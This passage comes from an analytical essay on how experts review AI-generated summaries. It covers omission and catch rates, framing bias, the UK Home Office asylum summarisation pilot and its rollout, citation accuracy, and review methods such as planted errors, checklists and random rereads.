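or about 3.4%. (If the analysts repair the 17 and approve them too, the share is 3.3%.) With the 62% that the radiologists achieved on omissions, it would be 2.0%. If the analysts never open the sources, they will catch hardly any, and it stays close to 5%. The clinicians in the CARE study, who had the source open and were looking for omissions, found about half.

A bank knows only about the 17 profiles that its analysts sent back. If it treats those as the full count, it will put the model's omission rate at 1.7% instead of 5%. It would have the same record if the model really did omit something in 1.7% of profiles and the analysts caught every case, so it can't tell from a low number of corrections alone whether the model is good or the review is poor.

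Halving the share of profiles in which the model makes omissions, from 5% to 2.5%, would help about as much as doubling the share of these that analysts catch, from one third to two thirds. Either change would reduce the share of approved profiles with an omission from 3.4% to 1.7%. Analysts may well relax as the model gets better, but even if they stopped catching anything, the share would be 2.5%, still below 3.4%.

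### What experts miss without a machine

Experts also miss things when they work alone. Taib and colleagues' readers missed 29% of the 14 cancers before they had any software, so nearly half of their misses with the software would probably have happened anyway. Shen and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 on 800 routine reports that no senior colleague had yet checked. Senior radiologists confirmed errors in 117 of them, about one in seven, and omissions were the most common kind.

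People also leave things out when they write summaries themselves. In the emergency department study, an audit of the 50 AI drafts found six omissions. The researchers then checked notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same cases, and 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. They conclude that these items had low salience. That is plausible, but the physicians may also share a habit of leaving out information that matters.

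The objection shows that a catch rate can't settle whether a bank should use a model. For that, the bank has to compare the whole process with and without it. Suppose an analyst who reads the full auditor's report has a 70% chance of noticing the loan to the director's relative. With the model, suppose the summary includes the loan 60% of the time, she notices it in 95% of those cases, and she catches a third of the omissions. Her chance of learning about the loan is

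0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.33 ≈ 0.70

so the model makes no difference to what she learns and saves her most of a day. If she never opens the report, her chance falls to 57%. If the model is good enough to include such facts nine times in ten, her chance is at least 86%, even if she reads nothing but the summary.

These numbers are all invented, but measurements of overall performance do sometimes show a benefit from AI. Pesapane points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a week after the study by Taib and colleagues appeared, the same journal published another in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards the level of breast specialists. The two results are compatible because Taib and colleagues selected cases in which the software failed.

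An average error rate does not show which cases go wrong. Shen and colleagues' two attending radiologists missed largely different errors, so each had a good chance of catching an error the other missed. A model's omissions may follow a pattern. If it tends to leave out loans to directors' relatives, it will do so in file after file, and every analyst who relies on its summaries will miss the same kind of customer.

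## How a summary affects the expert's decision

A summary can change an expert's decision even if it contains nothing false and leaves out nothing important. The order of the facts, the space each one gets and the tone of the description can all influence the expert.

Suppose a woman tells an asylum official that police came to her home and beat her. Early in the interview she says three officers came, and later she corrects this to four. One summary might begin, "The applicant describes a beating by police at her home. She first said that three officers came, then corrected this to four." Another might begin, "The applicant changed the number of officers from three to four. She claims that police beat her at her home." Both summaries contain the same facts, but an official who first reads about the changed number may go through the transcript looking for contradictions, and the word "claims"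 may make the official doubt the beating before reading her account of it.

The influence of a summary is the change it makes to the probability of a decision:

influence = P(refusal | summary and transcript) − P(refusal | transcript alone)

A checker can find errors in a summary by comparing it with the original document, but measuring its influence requires studying the people who read it. Even a faultless summary may influence every official who reads it, and one with a minor error, such as a misspelt street name, may influence nobody. Influence can also make a sound decision more likely, for example when a summary begins with a medical letter, mentioned on page 41, that a tired official would have overlooked.

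Summaries can change individual decisions without changing the average. If experts who read summaries refuse 50 applications they would otherwise have granted, and grant 50 they would otherwise have refused, the refusal rate stays the same, but 100 people receive a different decision.

### Tone and differences between groups

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* compared the framing of summaries with that of the media interviews and Amazon reviews they summarized. Llama models and GPT-3.5 Turbo changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of cases, while Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, changed it in 34.5%. The models tended to tone down praise in the Amazon reviews.

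Those models are old, and the percentages measure wording, so on their own they don't show how many readers would decide differently. Some changes of tone are appropriate, since an official summary should probably be calmer than a frightened person's account, but a calm summary can make a serious event look minor.

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found that openly available models gave too little emphasis to emotionally weighty events when summarising life-story interviews. The summaries also differed by the interviewee's race and gender. They emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women, and they identified self-awareness as a value less often for Black men. Larger models did not necessarily do better, and some may have been more biased.

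Some differences between groups' summaries can come from the interviews themselves, because people's lives differ. A cleaner test changes only the person's gender in a file and has the model summarise both versions, so any consistent difference in emphasis comes from the model. This test is harder to use with asylum claims, because gender and nationality are often part of the reason for the persecution. For example, a woman's account of escaping a forced marriage may describe a different risk if the file says she is a man.

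### The Home Office pilot

The British Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, tested a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation in 2024. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) explains that interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more and place a heavy mental load on officials. The tool uses a language model to write a short summary of the transcript. (The department tested a second tool, which searches and summarises its policy information on applicants' home countries, in a separate pilot.)

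The Home Office chose two decision-making units because they were available. For eight weeks in May and June, 60 officials used the tool and 15 worked without it. For another eight weeks in September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

Technical specialists checked every summary before an official could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way.

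Officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. The Home Office based its survey results on 26 replies from the first phase. Of these respondents, 77% felt that the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% would continue using it, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users, which would be six of the 26, were not fully confident in the summaries. Some doubt may be useful, because it gives an official a reason to open the transcript.

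The summaries did not show where in the transcript their information came from. The designers left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple, and some officials said the summaries saved them little time as a result.

Reviewers checked the quality of decisions in a selection of finished cases from both groups. They upheld a similar proportion of decisions in each group, and when they did not uphold one, the reason never concerned the tool. In 11 interviews, no official thought the summary had influenced or could influence a decision. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality.

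### How much the pilot can show

Specialists removed the worst 9% of summaries before officials saw them, so the pilot measured the effect of checked summaries. It can't show what officials would have done with the removed ones.

Removing those cases may also have made the tool look faster. If the model did worse on long or confusing interviews, the removal took some of the hardest cases out of the group with the tool but not out of the comparison group. If 9% of cases are hard and take twice as long as the rest, for example, leaving them out lowers the average from 72 minutes to about 66, so about six of the 23 minutes saved could have come from removing them. The Home Office also doesn't say that it assigned officials or cases to the two groups at random, so the groups could have differed in other ways.

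The quality check could have missed a substantial effect. Suppose reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases and sustained 80% of the decisions in each group. The margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 334 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 95) ≈ 0.09

or nine percentage points. The tool could therefore have reduced the true share of sound decisions from 80% to 72% without producing a statistically significant difference. The reviewers checked only a sample, so the real margin was wider.

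The interviews are weak evidence about how a summary influences officials' decisions, because officials don't know what they would have decided without it. The physicians who reviewed drafted replies to patients also mostly trusted the drafts, but they missed most of the faulty ones.

The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test every characteristic. A nationality that made up a tenth of the cases would have had only about 33 cases in one group and ten in the other. The department also cautioned that the units were not representative and that the methods relied on self-reporting. It recommended a larger evaluation after any rollout.

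### The rollout in 2026

On 20 April 2026, a week before the tool went live, a minister gave Parliament a written answer to a question about error rates, citing the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). The minister also said that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the evaluation methods.

Another member of Parliament asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. On 28 April, Norris replied that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks cover whether they have considered every supporting document submitted. The department was also setting up ways to report errors. Norris did not mention checking each summary before an official reads it, which was the safeguard in the pilot.

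Specialists have since checked a sample of 203 summaries, between April and July, and found that 22% failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, which is 15% of the original 203. Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation that wants the tools suspended, compares both percentages with the pilot's 9%.

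If the 203 were a random sample, 30 failures would be consistent with a true rate of about 10% to 20%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the increase. But the pilot and the later checks may have used different standards. According to the department's explanation, quoted in Illingworth (2026), *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, a summary fails the later checks if specialists judge that it isn't useful for getting to know the case or score it 2 or below for consistency. They also score relevance, which includes whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't make it fail. A summary that omits an applicant's second arrest could therefore pass if the specialist still finds it useful and consistent, so the failure rate may understate serious omissions.

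According to Open Rights Group, the specialists checked only about 0.3% of summaries. That figure is based on an estimate of 70,000 cases over the four months, because the department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. A sample of 203 is large enough to give a rough overall failure rate, but if the estimate is even roughly right, officials received nearly all summaries unchecked. Officials can report faulty summaries to an inbox. Illingworth found that it had received only seven reports in four months, but that count is weak evidence of how many summaries are faulty.

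It isn't clear whether the tool has sped up the asylum system. EIN reports that the monthly number of initial decisions since April was about 42% lower than a year earlier, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. But Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the number of people waiting for an initial decision halved in the year to June. Most of that year came before the rollout, and staffing and the number of new claims also affect all these figures.

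### Whether officials still read the transcript

The Home Office's main defence is that the tool doesn't replace anything. A spokesperson said trained caseworkers make the decisions, and AI tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. The most serious legal objection largely disappears if officials do read every transcript in full. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion by three barristers commissioned by Open Rights Group, concludes that relying on a summary "at the expense of" the full evidence risks an unlawful decision, but that using it as an aid would raise no such issue if the official still properly considers all the evidence.

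The barristers doubt that this happens. They argue that it is hard to see how the tool could save time if an official must read the whole transcript to confirm the summary. Illingworth makes a similar point, since the pilot measured the 23 minutes as time saved on reviewing transcripts.

Officials could save time with the summary and still read the whole transcript. The Home Office designed the tool partly to help them refamiliarise themselves with a case, and users described the summary as a refresher. An official could read the 50-page transcript once, then read only the summary when returning to the case a week later. The average time per case doesn't show whether officials do this or never read the transcript properly.

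An official reading a long transcript late in the day will miss things, so it is also fair to compare the tool with how people actually read. The barristers accept that reducing the mental load should help officials identify the relevant facts. Speed also matters to applicants. In EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*, the department says the tools will prevent people from being "stuck in limbo" and give quicker answers to those in need.

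But a summary can still influence an official who is required to read everything. In the mammogram study, the readers could see the whole image and still found fewer cancers when the software had left them unmarked. An official who reads the summary first may pay less attention to parts of the transcript that it doesn't mention. Officials can also read all the evidence without checking the summary against it. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign briefing (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), the Home Office doesn't require caseworkers to verify the tool's output against the original material.

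### Whether applicants should see the summary

The Home Office doesn't tell applicants that it uses the tool. It said in reply to a freedom of information request that this is because the tool is an additional aid and the decision-maker must still review the full transcript.

The barristers argue that fairness under common law gives applicants a right to know that the department is using AI in their case and how, and to see the summary. They point to what an applicant could lose through a mistake and to applicants' ability to correct an account of their own interview. They consider the department's failure to tell applicants about its use of AI "likely to be unlawful".

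The barristers also rely on data protection law, which gives people rights to see their personal data and to have inaccurate data corrected. The law's immigration exemption applies only where using those rights would be likely to prejudice immigration control or related investigations, and the barristers can't foresee how that would arise here. They wrote the opinion for a campaign group, and it is not a court ruling. It would matter to a court whether officials actually read the full transcript.

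Showing applicants the summary would also have a practical advantage. They were present at the interview, so they may notice what the summary leaves out, as a doctor may when reading an AI scribe's note of a consultation. Applicants can already correct the record of the interview, as Illingworth points out, but they cannot correct the summary, which an official may read first.

This safeguard would have limits. Many applicants would need a translation, and the exchange could take longer than the 23 minutes saved. An applicant can correct a wrong date, but it is less obvious how they would correct a summary that opens with a discrepancy and reaches the beating two paragraphs later. They could object to the emphasis, but an official may reasonably consider the discrepancy important.

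The dispute was unresolved in October 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found no plans for an independent audit. Bot Mutiny reports that the borders inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information while considering which topics to inspect, and that the Home Office had committed to publishing updated evaluations. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4 in January. If this includes the version the Home Office uses, the department will have to change models and measure the error rate again.

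### Comparing decisions with and without summaries

A direct test of a summary's influence would have officials decide the same claims with and without the summary. Two officials can disagree about a claim even when both have read only the transcript, so the test also needs to measure that disagreement.

For example, the Home Office could randomly divide a set of closed claims into two groups and have two officials decide each claim independently. In one group, both officials would have only the transcript. In the other, one of them would also have the summary. Suppose the officials disagree on 20% of claims in the first group and 26% in the second. The extra six points would be evidence that the summaries changed decisions, even if the overall refusal rate stayed the same. A study would need about 770 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is a lot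 of work, but the number is small compared with the tens of thousands of claims the tool may affect.

Such a test should include summaries that specialists would reject, unless specialists check every summary in daily use. The officials should work under their normal time limits, because they may read a transcript more carefully when they have more time than usual.

Some summaries might help officials notice evidence they would otherwise have missed, so more disagreement between officials who used a summary and those who didn't would not show that the decisions were worse. To test whether they were, experienced reviewers could read the full files and judge the disputed decisions without knowing which official had used a summary. Appeals are a less complete measure because applicants appeal against refusals, so a rise in mistaken grants would hardly affect the appeal results.

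A bank could run the same test on old customer files. It would have even less outside evidence to rely on, because customers it wrongly rejects may never learn why, and those it wrongly accepts have no reason to complain.

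## Ways of organising the review

Comparing decisions made with and without summaries can show an organisation whether its summaries change outcomes, but it doesn't help the analyst check the file in front of her. She needs a procedure for that, and the bank needs a way to find out how many errors she misses. Each procedure below meets one of these needs, and most catch some kinds of error much better than others.

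### Source references

A source reference links a statement in the model's text to the passage it is supposed to be based on. If the summary invents a subsidiary in Madeira, the reviewer can open the reference and see that the passage is about something else. References also help with distortions if the reviewer compares the wording closely. They don't help with omissions, because a fact missing from the text has no reference.

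The model also writes the references, and many of them don't support the claims they are attached to. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with references. For the commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. A reviewer who checks only that each link leads to a page on the right topic would miss most of the unsupported claims.

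The test was strict, because a reference at the end of a passage was treated as the source for every unreferenced sentence before it, and the LLM judge counted uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a different test in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Pointing to a page of a single auditor's report should also be easier than citing the web. Customer profiles are closer to the test, and for them the amount of searching matters. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4.

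References can also make a reviewer more trusting. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites research showing that more citations make an answer seem more credible whether or not they support it. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Those who saw the supporting facts highlighted took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 seconds for the others, but recognised 55% of the wrong answers rather than 72%.

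Interface design may reduce this problem. In a lab study for *Attribution Gradients* (2025), participants who could unfold the evidence behind a citation without leaving the page revised AI-written claims substantially better for about the same effort. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes software that opens the patient's notes at the matching sentence when a doctor clicks on the summary. The 46 clinicians and trainees who tried it rated its usability at 86 out of 100, but the study didn't test whether they found errors, and one of its authors works for a vendor. The software classes a summary sentence as verified if its embedding is close enough to that of a sentence in the notes, so "The loan is secured" and "The loan is not secured" might well pass as a match.

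### A list of required facts

Before she opens the summary, the analyst can write down what she needs to know about any company of this kind. She then looks for each item in the summary and searches the source for any that are missing. She will catch only the omissions she anticipated. If she writes the list after reading the summary, she will probably include only what the summary already covers.

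Concrete items work better than general ones, at least for LLM judges. Fox and colleagues tested how well a judge could tell notes with an omission from complete ones, where guessing scores 0.5. The judge scored 0.57 with abstract quality criteria, 0.65 with a checklist of about 25 items and 0.82 with a list of about 62 facts. On another set of notes, 62 facts did no better than 39. So "Has the company lent money to a director or a director's relative?" is a better item than "Are the company's finances covered?", but a longer list isn't always better. However, a model drew up these lists from the consultations themselves. The analyst writes hers without having seen the source, so she should expect to miss more.

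Reviewers can use the same checklist for many documents. *Gavel* (2026), which uses checklists to evaluate summaries of long legal cases, has a 29-item version for medical reviews, with items including the condition, the patients, the treatment and what the treatment was compared with. A tool can also link a list to the summary. The prototype in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) matches facts from a witness's testimony to statements in the summary and highlights facts the summary omits. The lawyer decides what to change.

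It is less clear that such lists save time. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, had a model extract a set list of facts about heart failure from patients' notes and summarise them with references. Eight physicians each answered 19 questions about eight patients. They took 9.5 minutes per patient and got 86.7% right with the summary, compared with 10.3 minutes and 88.1% without it. Both differences could be due to chance. Seven of the eight physicians said the summaries would save them time.

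### Comparing a document with a set of rules

An organisation can also have the model compare the document with a fixed standard instead of writing a free-form summary. *Supervisory screening with large language models* (Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil, 2026), published in August as Bulletin 134 of the Bank for International Settlements, does this for banking supervisors, using prospectuses for Additional Tier 1 bonds. Banks issue these bonds so that investors bear losses if the bank gets into serious trouble. Capital rules set out when that must happen, and the prospectus gives that bond's terms.

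1. The model receives the rules and the prospectus, finds the passages in each that deal with the same requirement, and quotes both.
2. It labels each difference as a narrowing, an expansion, an omission, an ambiguity or a contradiction.
3. The researchers run the comparison five times, merge equivalent findings and rank them by how many runs produced them.
4. Supervisors and lawyers decide whether each difference is permitted and whether it matters.

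A summary has to leave out minor points, but the instructions here forbid the model to do so. Having the rules also helps the model notice what a document omits. The *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 134* describes a rule that required action without delay and within a month at the latest. One prospectus kept the deadline but omitted "without delay", which someone reading only the prospectus would be unlikely to notice.

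The researchers ran GPT-5.5 Pro five times on prospectuses from ten large European banks and found 79 differences that recurred in at least four runs. They then tested the method on two bonds whose wording later caused trouble. Swiss rules required that Credit Suisse's investors could be made to bear losses before the bank received public support, but the prospectus counted only support that improved the bank's capital. This wording became the subject of a legal dispute after Swiss authorities wrote off bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion francs in March 2023. At Yes Bank in India, a 2013 bond required shareholders to bear losses first, a condition the rules dropped in 2015. When the bank failed in 2020, its 2016 and 2017 bonds were written off, but the 2013 bond was not.

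All five runs found the relevant difference in each case, and the Yes Bank finding did not appear for the two later bonds. The model might have remembered these famous disputes from its training data, so the researchers removed the names. They also edited either the rule or the prospectus so that the two agreed, and the finding disappeared. This is good evidence that the model responded to the text. But two known cases can't show how often it misses something, and Perez-Cruz and colleagues say that supervisors would have to measure this before routine use. The ranking also reflects how consistently the model reports a difference, which isn't the same as how much the difference matters.

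A bank could write its own requirements in this form (for example, "The company has not lent money to its directors or their relatives") and have a model compare them with each auditor's report. Like the list, this comparison would cover only what somebody had thought to write down.

### Reading the key passages first

If a reviewer reads the most important parts of the source before the summary, she forms a view that the summary hasn't shaped and may learn facts that it omits. She will still miss whatever is in the parts she doesn't read. In an auditor's report, she might start with the auditors' opinion, the notes on dealings with directors and their families, and any events after the end of the financial year.

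Several experiments suggest that order matters, though they tested AI advice rather than summaries. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support harmed their judgements more when they saw it before making their own. Judging first doesn't fully protect people from the AI's influence, since participants in the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own independent one, and more under time pressure.

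When the AI is usually right, experts can do worse if they see its opinion later. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% if they saw it second and 75% without it. The difference between 85% and 82% could be chance, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians had little to gain from resisting its opinion. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found similar gains in accuracy with either order, and physicians who diagnosed first ended up agreeing with the AI more.

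The case for reading first is therefore stronger for omissions than for advice, because the analyst can't weigh a loan she has never read about, however good the model's judgement is.

### Comparing two summaries

If two models summarise the same report separately, the analyst can find gaps in each summary by looking for facts that appear only in the other. As with two translations, a contradiction means that at least one is wrong, but comparing them won't reveal errors or omissions that both share.

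The five runs in the bulletin produced 193 distinct differences, of which 56 appeared in only one run and 45 in all five. From these counts, an average run found about 58% of the 193, and two runs would have found about 76%. Some of the rarer findings were surely trivial or mistaken, so the loss from using one run is smaller than these percentages suggest.

Suppose each summary has a 60% chance of including the loan. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one includes it is

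1 − 0.4² = 0.84

If both models drop short notes from late in a document, the chance could be little better than 60%. Using models from different developers should help, as should giving them different questions, such as one about repayment and one about people connected with the company.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many important facts both summaries missed. Suppose one summary contains 20 important facts, the other contains 18, and 12 appear in both. The second contains 12 of the first one's 20 facts, or 60%. If it contains 60% of all the important facts, there are 18 / 0.6 = 30 of them. The two summaries contain 26 between them, so about four are missing from both. If the models tend to miss the same facts, their summaries will overlap more and this estimate will be too low.

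The analyst should see the differences herself. If a third model merges the two summaries into one, it may drop the loan again.

### Planted errors

A bank can put known errors into some summaries and count how many its analysts catch. This measures the share of errors they catch, which a count of corrections can't do, but it doesn't find real errors.

Reviewers can miss even obvious errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 30 people judged each text, and each also received an example with a very prominent hallucination. After the researchers removed everyone who had missed it, only 19 to 22 judgements per text remained. In another part of the study, experts checked a sample of the passages that paid online workers had marked as errors, and slightly over half contained no error. The researchers suspect that the workers marked facts they couldn't quickly find in a long source. A test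 therefore also needs sound summaries, so that false alarms can be counted.

The bank whose analysts sent back 17 profiles in 1,000 can use planted errors to estimate how many profiles were faulty. If the analysts catch 10 of 30 planted omissions, they catch about a third, and the model probably left something out of about 51 profiles. If they catch 29 of 30, the figure is about 18. With only 30 planted omissions, the estimate is rough. Ten catches would fit a true catch rate anywhere from about 20% to 50%, which would mean between 34 and 85 faulty profiles.

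The calculation works only if planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. Adding an invented subsidiary to a summary doesn't test whether reviewers would notice a missing loan. To test for omissions, it is better to delete an important fact from a summary that includes it. Somebody outside the review must keep a record of every planted error and correct it before anyone decides the case. For asylum claims, closed files are safer, although officials who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

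### Random full rereads

The most thorough check is to choose finished files at random and have an expert read each source in full, preferably before seeing the summary. This can catch every kind of error, including omissions that nobody anticipated. It is far too slow for every file, so it is mainly used to estimate how many failures remain in the others.

Suppose the bank rereads *n* files and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

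(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If 30 files are checked and none has a failure, the failure rate could still be nearly 10%. With no failures in 300 files, the upper bound is just under 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce at least one failure in at least 95% of such samples. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

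A file counts as clean if the rereader found no failures in it. If she notices only 70% of failures, 300 clean files support a failure rate below about 1.4%, rather than the 1% they would support if she noticed every failure.

The sample must be random because the formula is valid only if every file had the same chance of selection. If analysts pick the files, they may choose short ones or ones they remember as straightforward. Even a random sample may provide little information about an unusual group. If a tenth of the bank's files are in Portuguese, a sample of 300 contains about 30 of them, and the bound for Portuguese files alone is about 10%.

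A clean sample is also evidence only about the system that produced it. Newer models can be worse at some tasks. In Onweller and colleagues' test, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54% for Opus 4.6, and from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for GPT-5.4, while Claude Sonnet improved from 52% to 59%. The bank should draw a new sample whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the type of document.

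### When checking uses up the time saved

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) used a language model to estimate how much a clinician would have to add to and delete from AI-drafted replies to patients. The model compared each draft with a clinician's own reply. The researchers collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians, used 144,000 for training and drew their test messages from the rest. They did not time anyone, although Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, which is based on the study, reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own.

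By this measure, the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%. Using another clinician's reply as a draft would reduce it by 24%, so differences between clinicians, rather than mistakes by the model, account for much of the mismatch. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, guesses that drafts help substantially when physicians edit less than 30% of the content, and that writing from scratch may be quicker when they have to edit 75%. The team leaves actual editing time to future work.

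In a study described in NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, replies took a median of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. Time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the saving.

The time available for checks depends on how long the work takes without the model. Let *T* be that time, *S* the time with the summary but before any extra checks, and *r* the share of cases in which the reviewer ends up reading the whole source after all. The checks use up the saving when they take

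C = (1 − r)T − S

In the Home Office pilot, reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it, so 23 minutes of extra checks would cancel the saving. If officials read the whole transcript in one case in five, the average saving would fall to about nine minutes. For the auditor's report, if a full read takes five hours, the summary takes ten minutes, and the analyst reads everything in one case in ten, she can spend an average of 260 minutes per report on checks before the bank loses time.

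A summary can save much less time when the source is short. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians needed a median of seven minutes to read a simulated patient record. Fact-checking models' answers for *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* took 10 to 60 minutes per review. A reviewer may as well read a source that takes only seven minutes.

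### Which procedures would find page 87

The times below are assumptions for one analyst and one report. The last two rows average the time over 10,000 files a year, of which the bank rereads 300.

| Procedure | Time per file | Would it find the omitted loan? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening every source reference | 30 minutes | No |
| List of required facts | 45 minutes | Yes, if the list includes loans to directors' relatives and the search works |
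| Comparison with the bank's rules | 20 minutes | Yes, if a rule covers such loans and the model finds the note |
| Key passages first | 30 minutes | Yes, if she reads the notes on directors and their families |
| Second summary | 15 minutes | At best three times in five |
| Planted errors | 1 minute | No, but they show how often analysts notice such gaps |
| Random full rereads | 9 minutes | About one time in 33, if the rereader notices the note |

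The list is probably the best place to start. The analyst sees that the summary doesn't mention loans to insiders, so she asks a model to search the report for them and quote any passage it finds. Liu and Liu's experiment with company filings suggests that a model can do this even if the fact had no influence on the summary it wrote. She should have the model search the Portuguese text, because an English translation may call the director an "administrator". A colleague who reads Portuguese can check the four lines in a minute or two.

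If she also reads the key passages and compares a second summary, the three checks take 90 minutes, and she still saves more than three hours. If she has time to read automated omission flags, they could add facts she didn't think to list. She could still miss something that no list mentions and both summaries leave out, such as a note on page 64 that the company's only factory is on land whose lease ends next year.

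## Where a person must still check the source

The checks that could find the loan on page 87 take an analyst anything from a quarter of an hour to most of a day, so a bank needs a reason to insist on them. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. The expert answers for the judgement.
2. To answer for it fairly, she needs some chance of finding a material error in the text she relies on.
3. She can't find an omission from the summary alone.
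4. So she needs some contact with the source that the summary did not select.

Step 4 requires much less than a full reading. The analyst can complete it by reading the notes on directors' dealings, or by searching the Portuguese text for facts on her own list. Opening the summary's source references isn't enough, because they lead only to passages the model used.

Step 2 has to cover every serious kind of error. If it required only a chance of catching the invented subsidiary, the analyst could answer for her decision by checking just the sentences in the summary, and step 4 wouldn't follow.

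### Relying on a tested process

Doctors act on blood tests they couldn't repeat themselves, and judges rely on interpreters. Both trust a process that other people have tested, and a bank could treat summaries the same way. If it has reread 300 randomly chosen files and found no failures in their summaries, an analyst could reasonably rely on the next summary, and whoever approved the tool would be responsible for anything that summary leaves out.

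For most routine files, experts can probably rely on a tested process without reading every source, but someone still has to read a sample of the sources to test it. Unlike a blood test, a summary doesn't answer one fixed question, so the process has to be tested for each task. A summary that serves credit officers well may omit what a money-laundering analyst needs.

The bank would also have to be honest about who is responsible for what. It shouldn't require an analyst who gets five minutes per profile and can't open the documents to sign a statement that she has reviewed the customer's file.

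A low failure rate is a weaker argument against checking the source when a decision can ruin somebody's life. Suppose an official refuses an asylum claim after a summary leaves out the applicant's second arrest. The low failure rate is a good reason for the office to use the tool, but the applicant's complaint that nobody considered the arrest still stands.

### Models that omit less than people

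Language models may soon leave fewer important facts out of a summary than tired readers miss in the full document. Suppose an official who reads a long transcript notices a decisive fact 80% of the time, and a model's summary includes it 95% of the time. Requiring officials to read the transcript instead of the summary would then make decisions worse.

The argument doesn't require that choice, since the official can use both. A better model does reduce the value of the extra check, though. A check is worth making if

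q × c × H > K

Here *q* is the chance that the summary omits a fact that would change the decision, and *c* is the chance that the check finds it. *H* is the harm of the wrong decision, and *K* is the burden of the check, including any harm from delay.

Suppose *q* is 1%, *c* is one half and a check takes an hour. The office then prevents one wrong decision for every 200 hours of checking, or about five working weeks. That much checking seems reasonable when a wrong decision could send somebody back to be tortured, but it would be far too much for a banker preparing for a routine meeting with a bakery.

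If a future model cut *q* to 0.01%, preventing one wrong decision would take 20,000 hours of checking, more than ten years of one official's work. Even an asylum office might then do more good by spending that time on longer interviews. Checking every file could therefore stop being worthwhile, but an office can't know that it has without measuring *q*, which still requires people to read sources.

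### Finding an omission without the source

An experienced analyst might object to step 3 because she can often sense when a summary has left something out. She knows what auditors' reports on family companies usually contain, so she would suspect an omission if a summary didn't mention dealings with directors.

Her experience can tell her how likely a gap is. Suppose 20% of such companies have lent money to insiders, and the model leaves such a loan out of the summary 40% of the time. When a summary mentions no loan, the chance that there is one is

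(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.09

That is high enough to justify looking at the report, but it is the same for every such company whose summary also doesn't mention the issue, as with the two auditor's reports that had identical summaries. The analyst still has to read the report to check whether the suspicion is right.

### The harm of delay

Checking also harms people waiting for a decision. Suppose an asylum office decides 1,000 claims a month and spends eight hours on each. If it adds an hour of checking to every claim without hiring anyone, it decides about 889, and about 111 more people are left waiting each month. While they wait, they may be unable to work or may be separated from their children.

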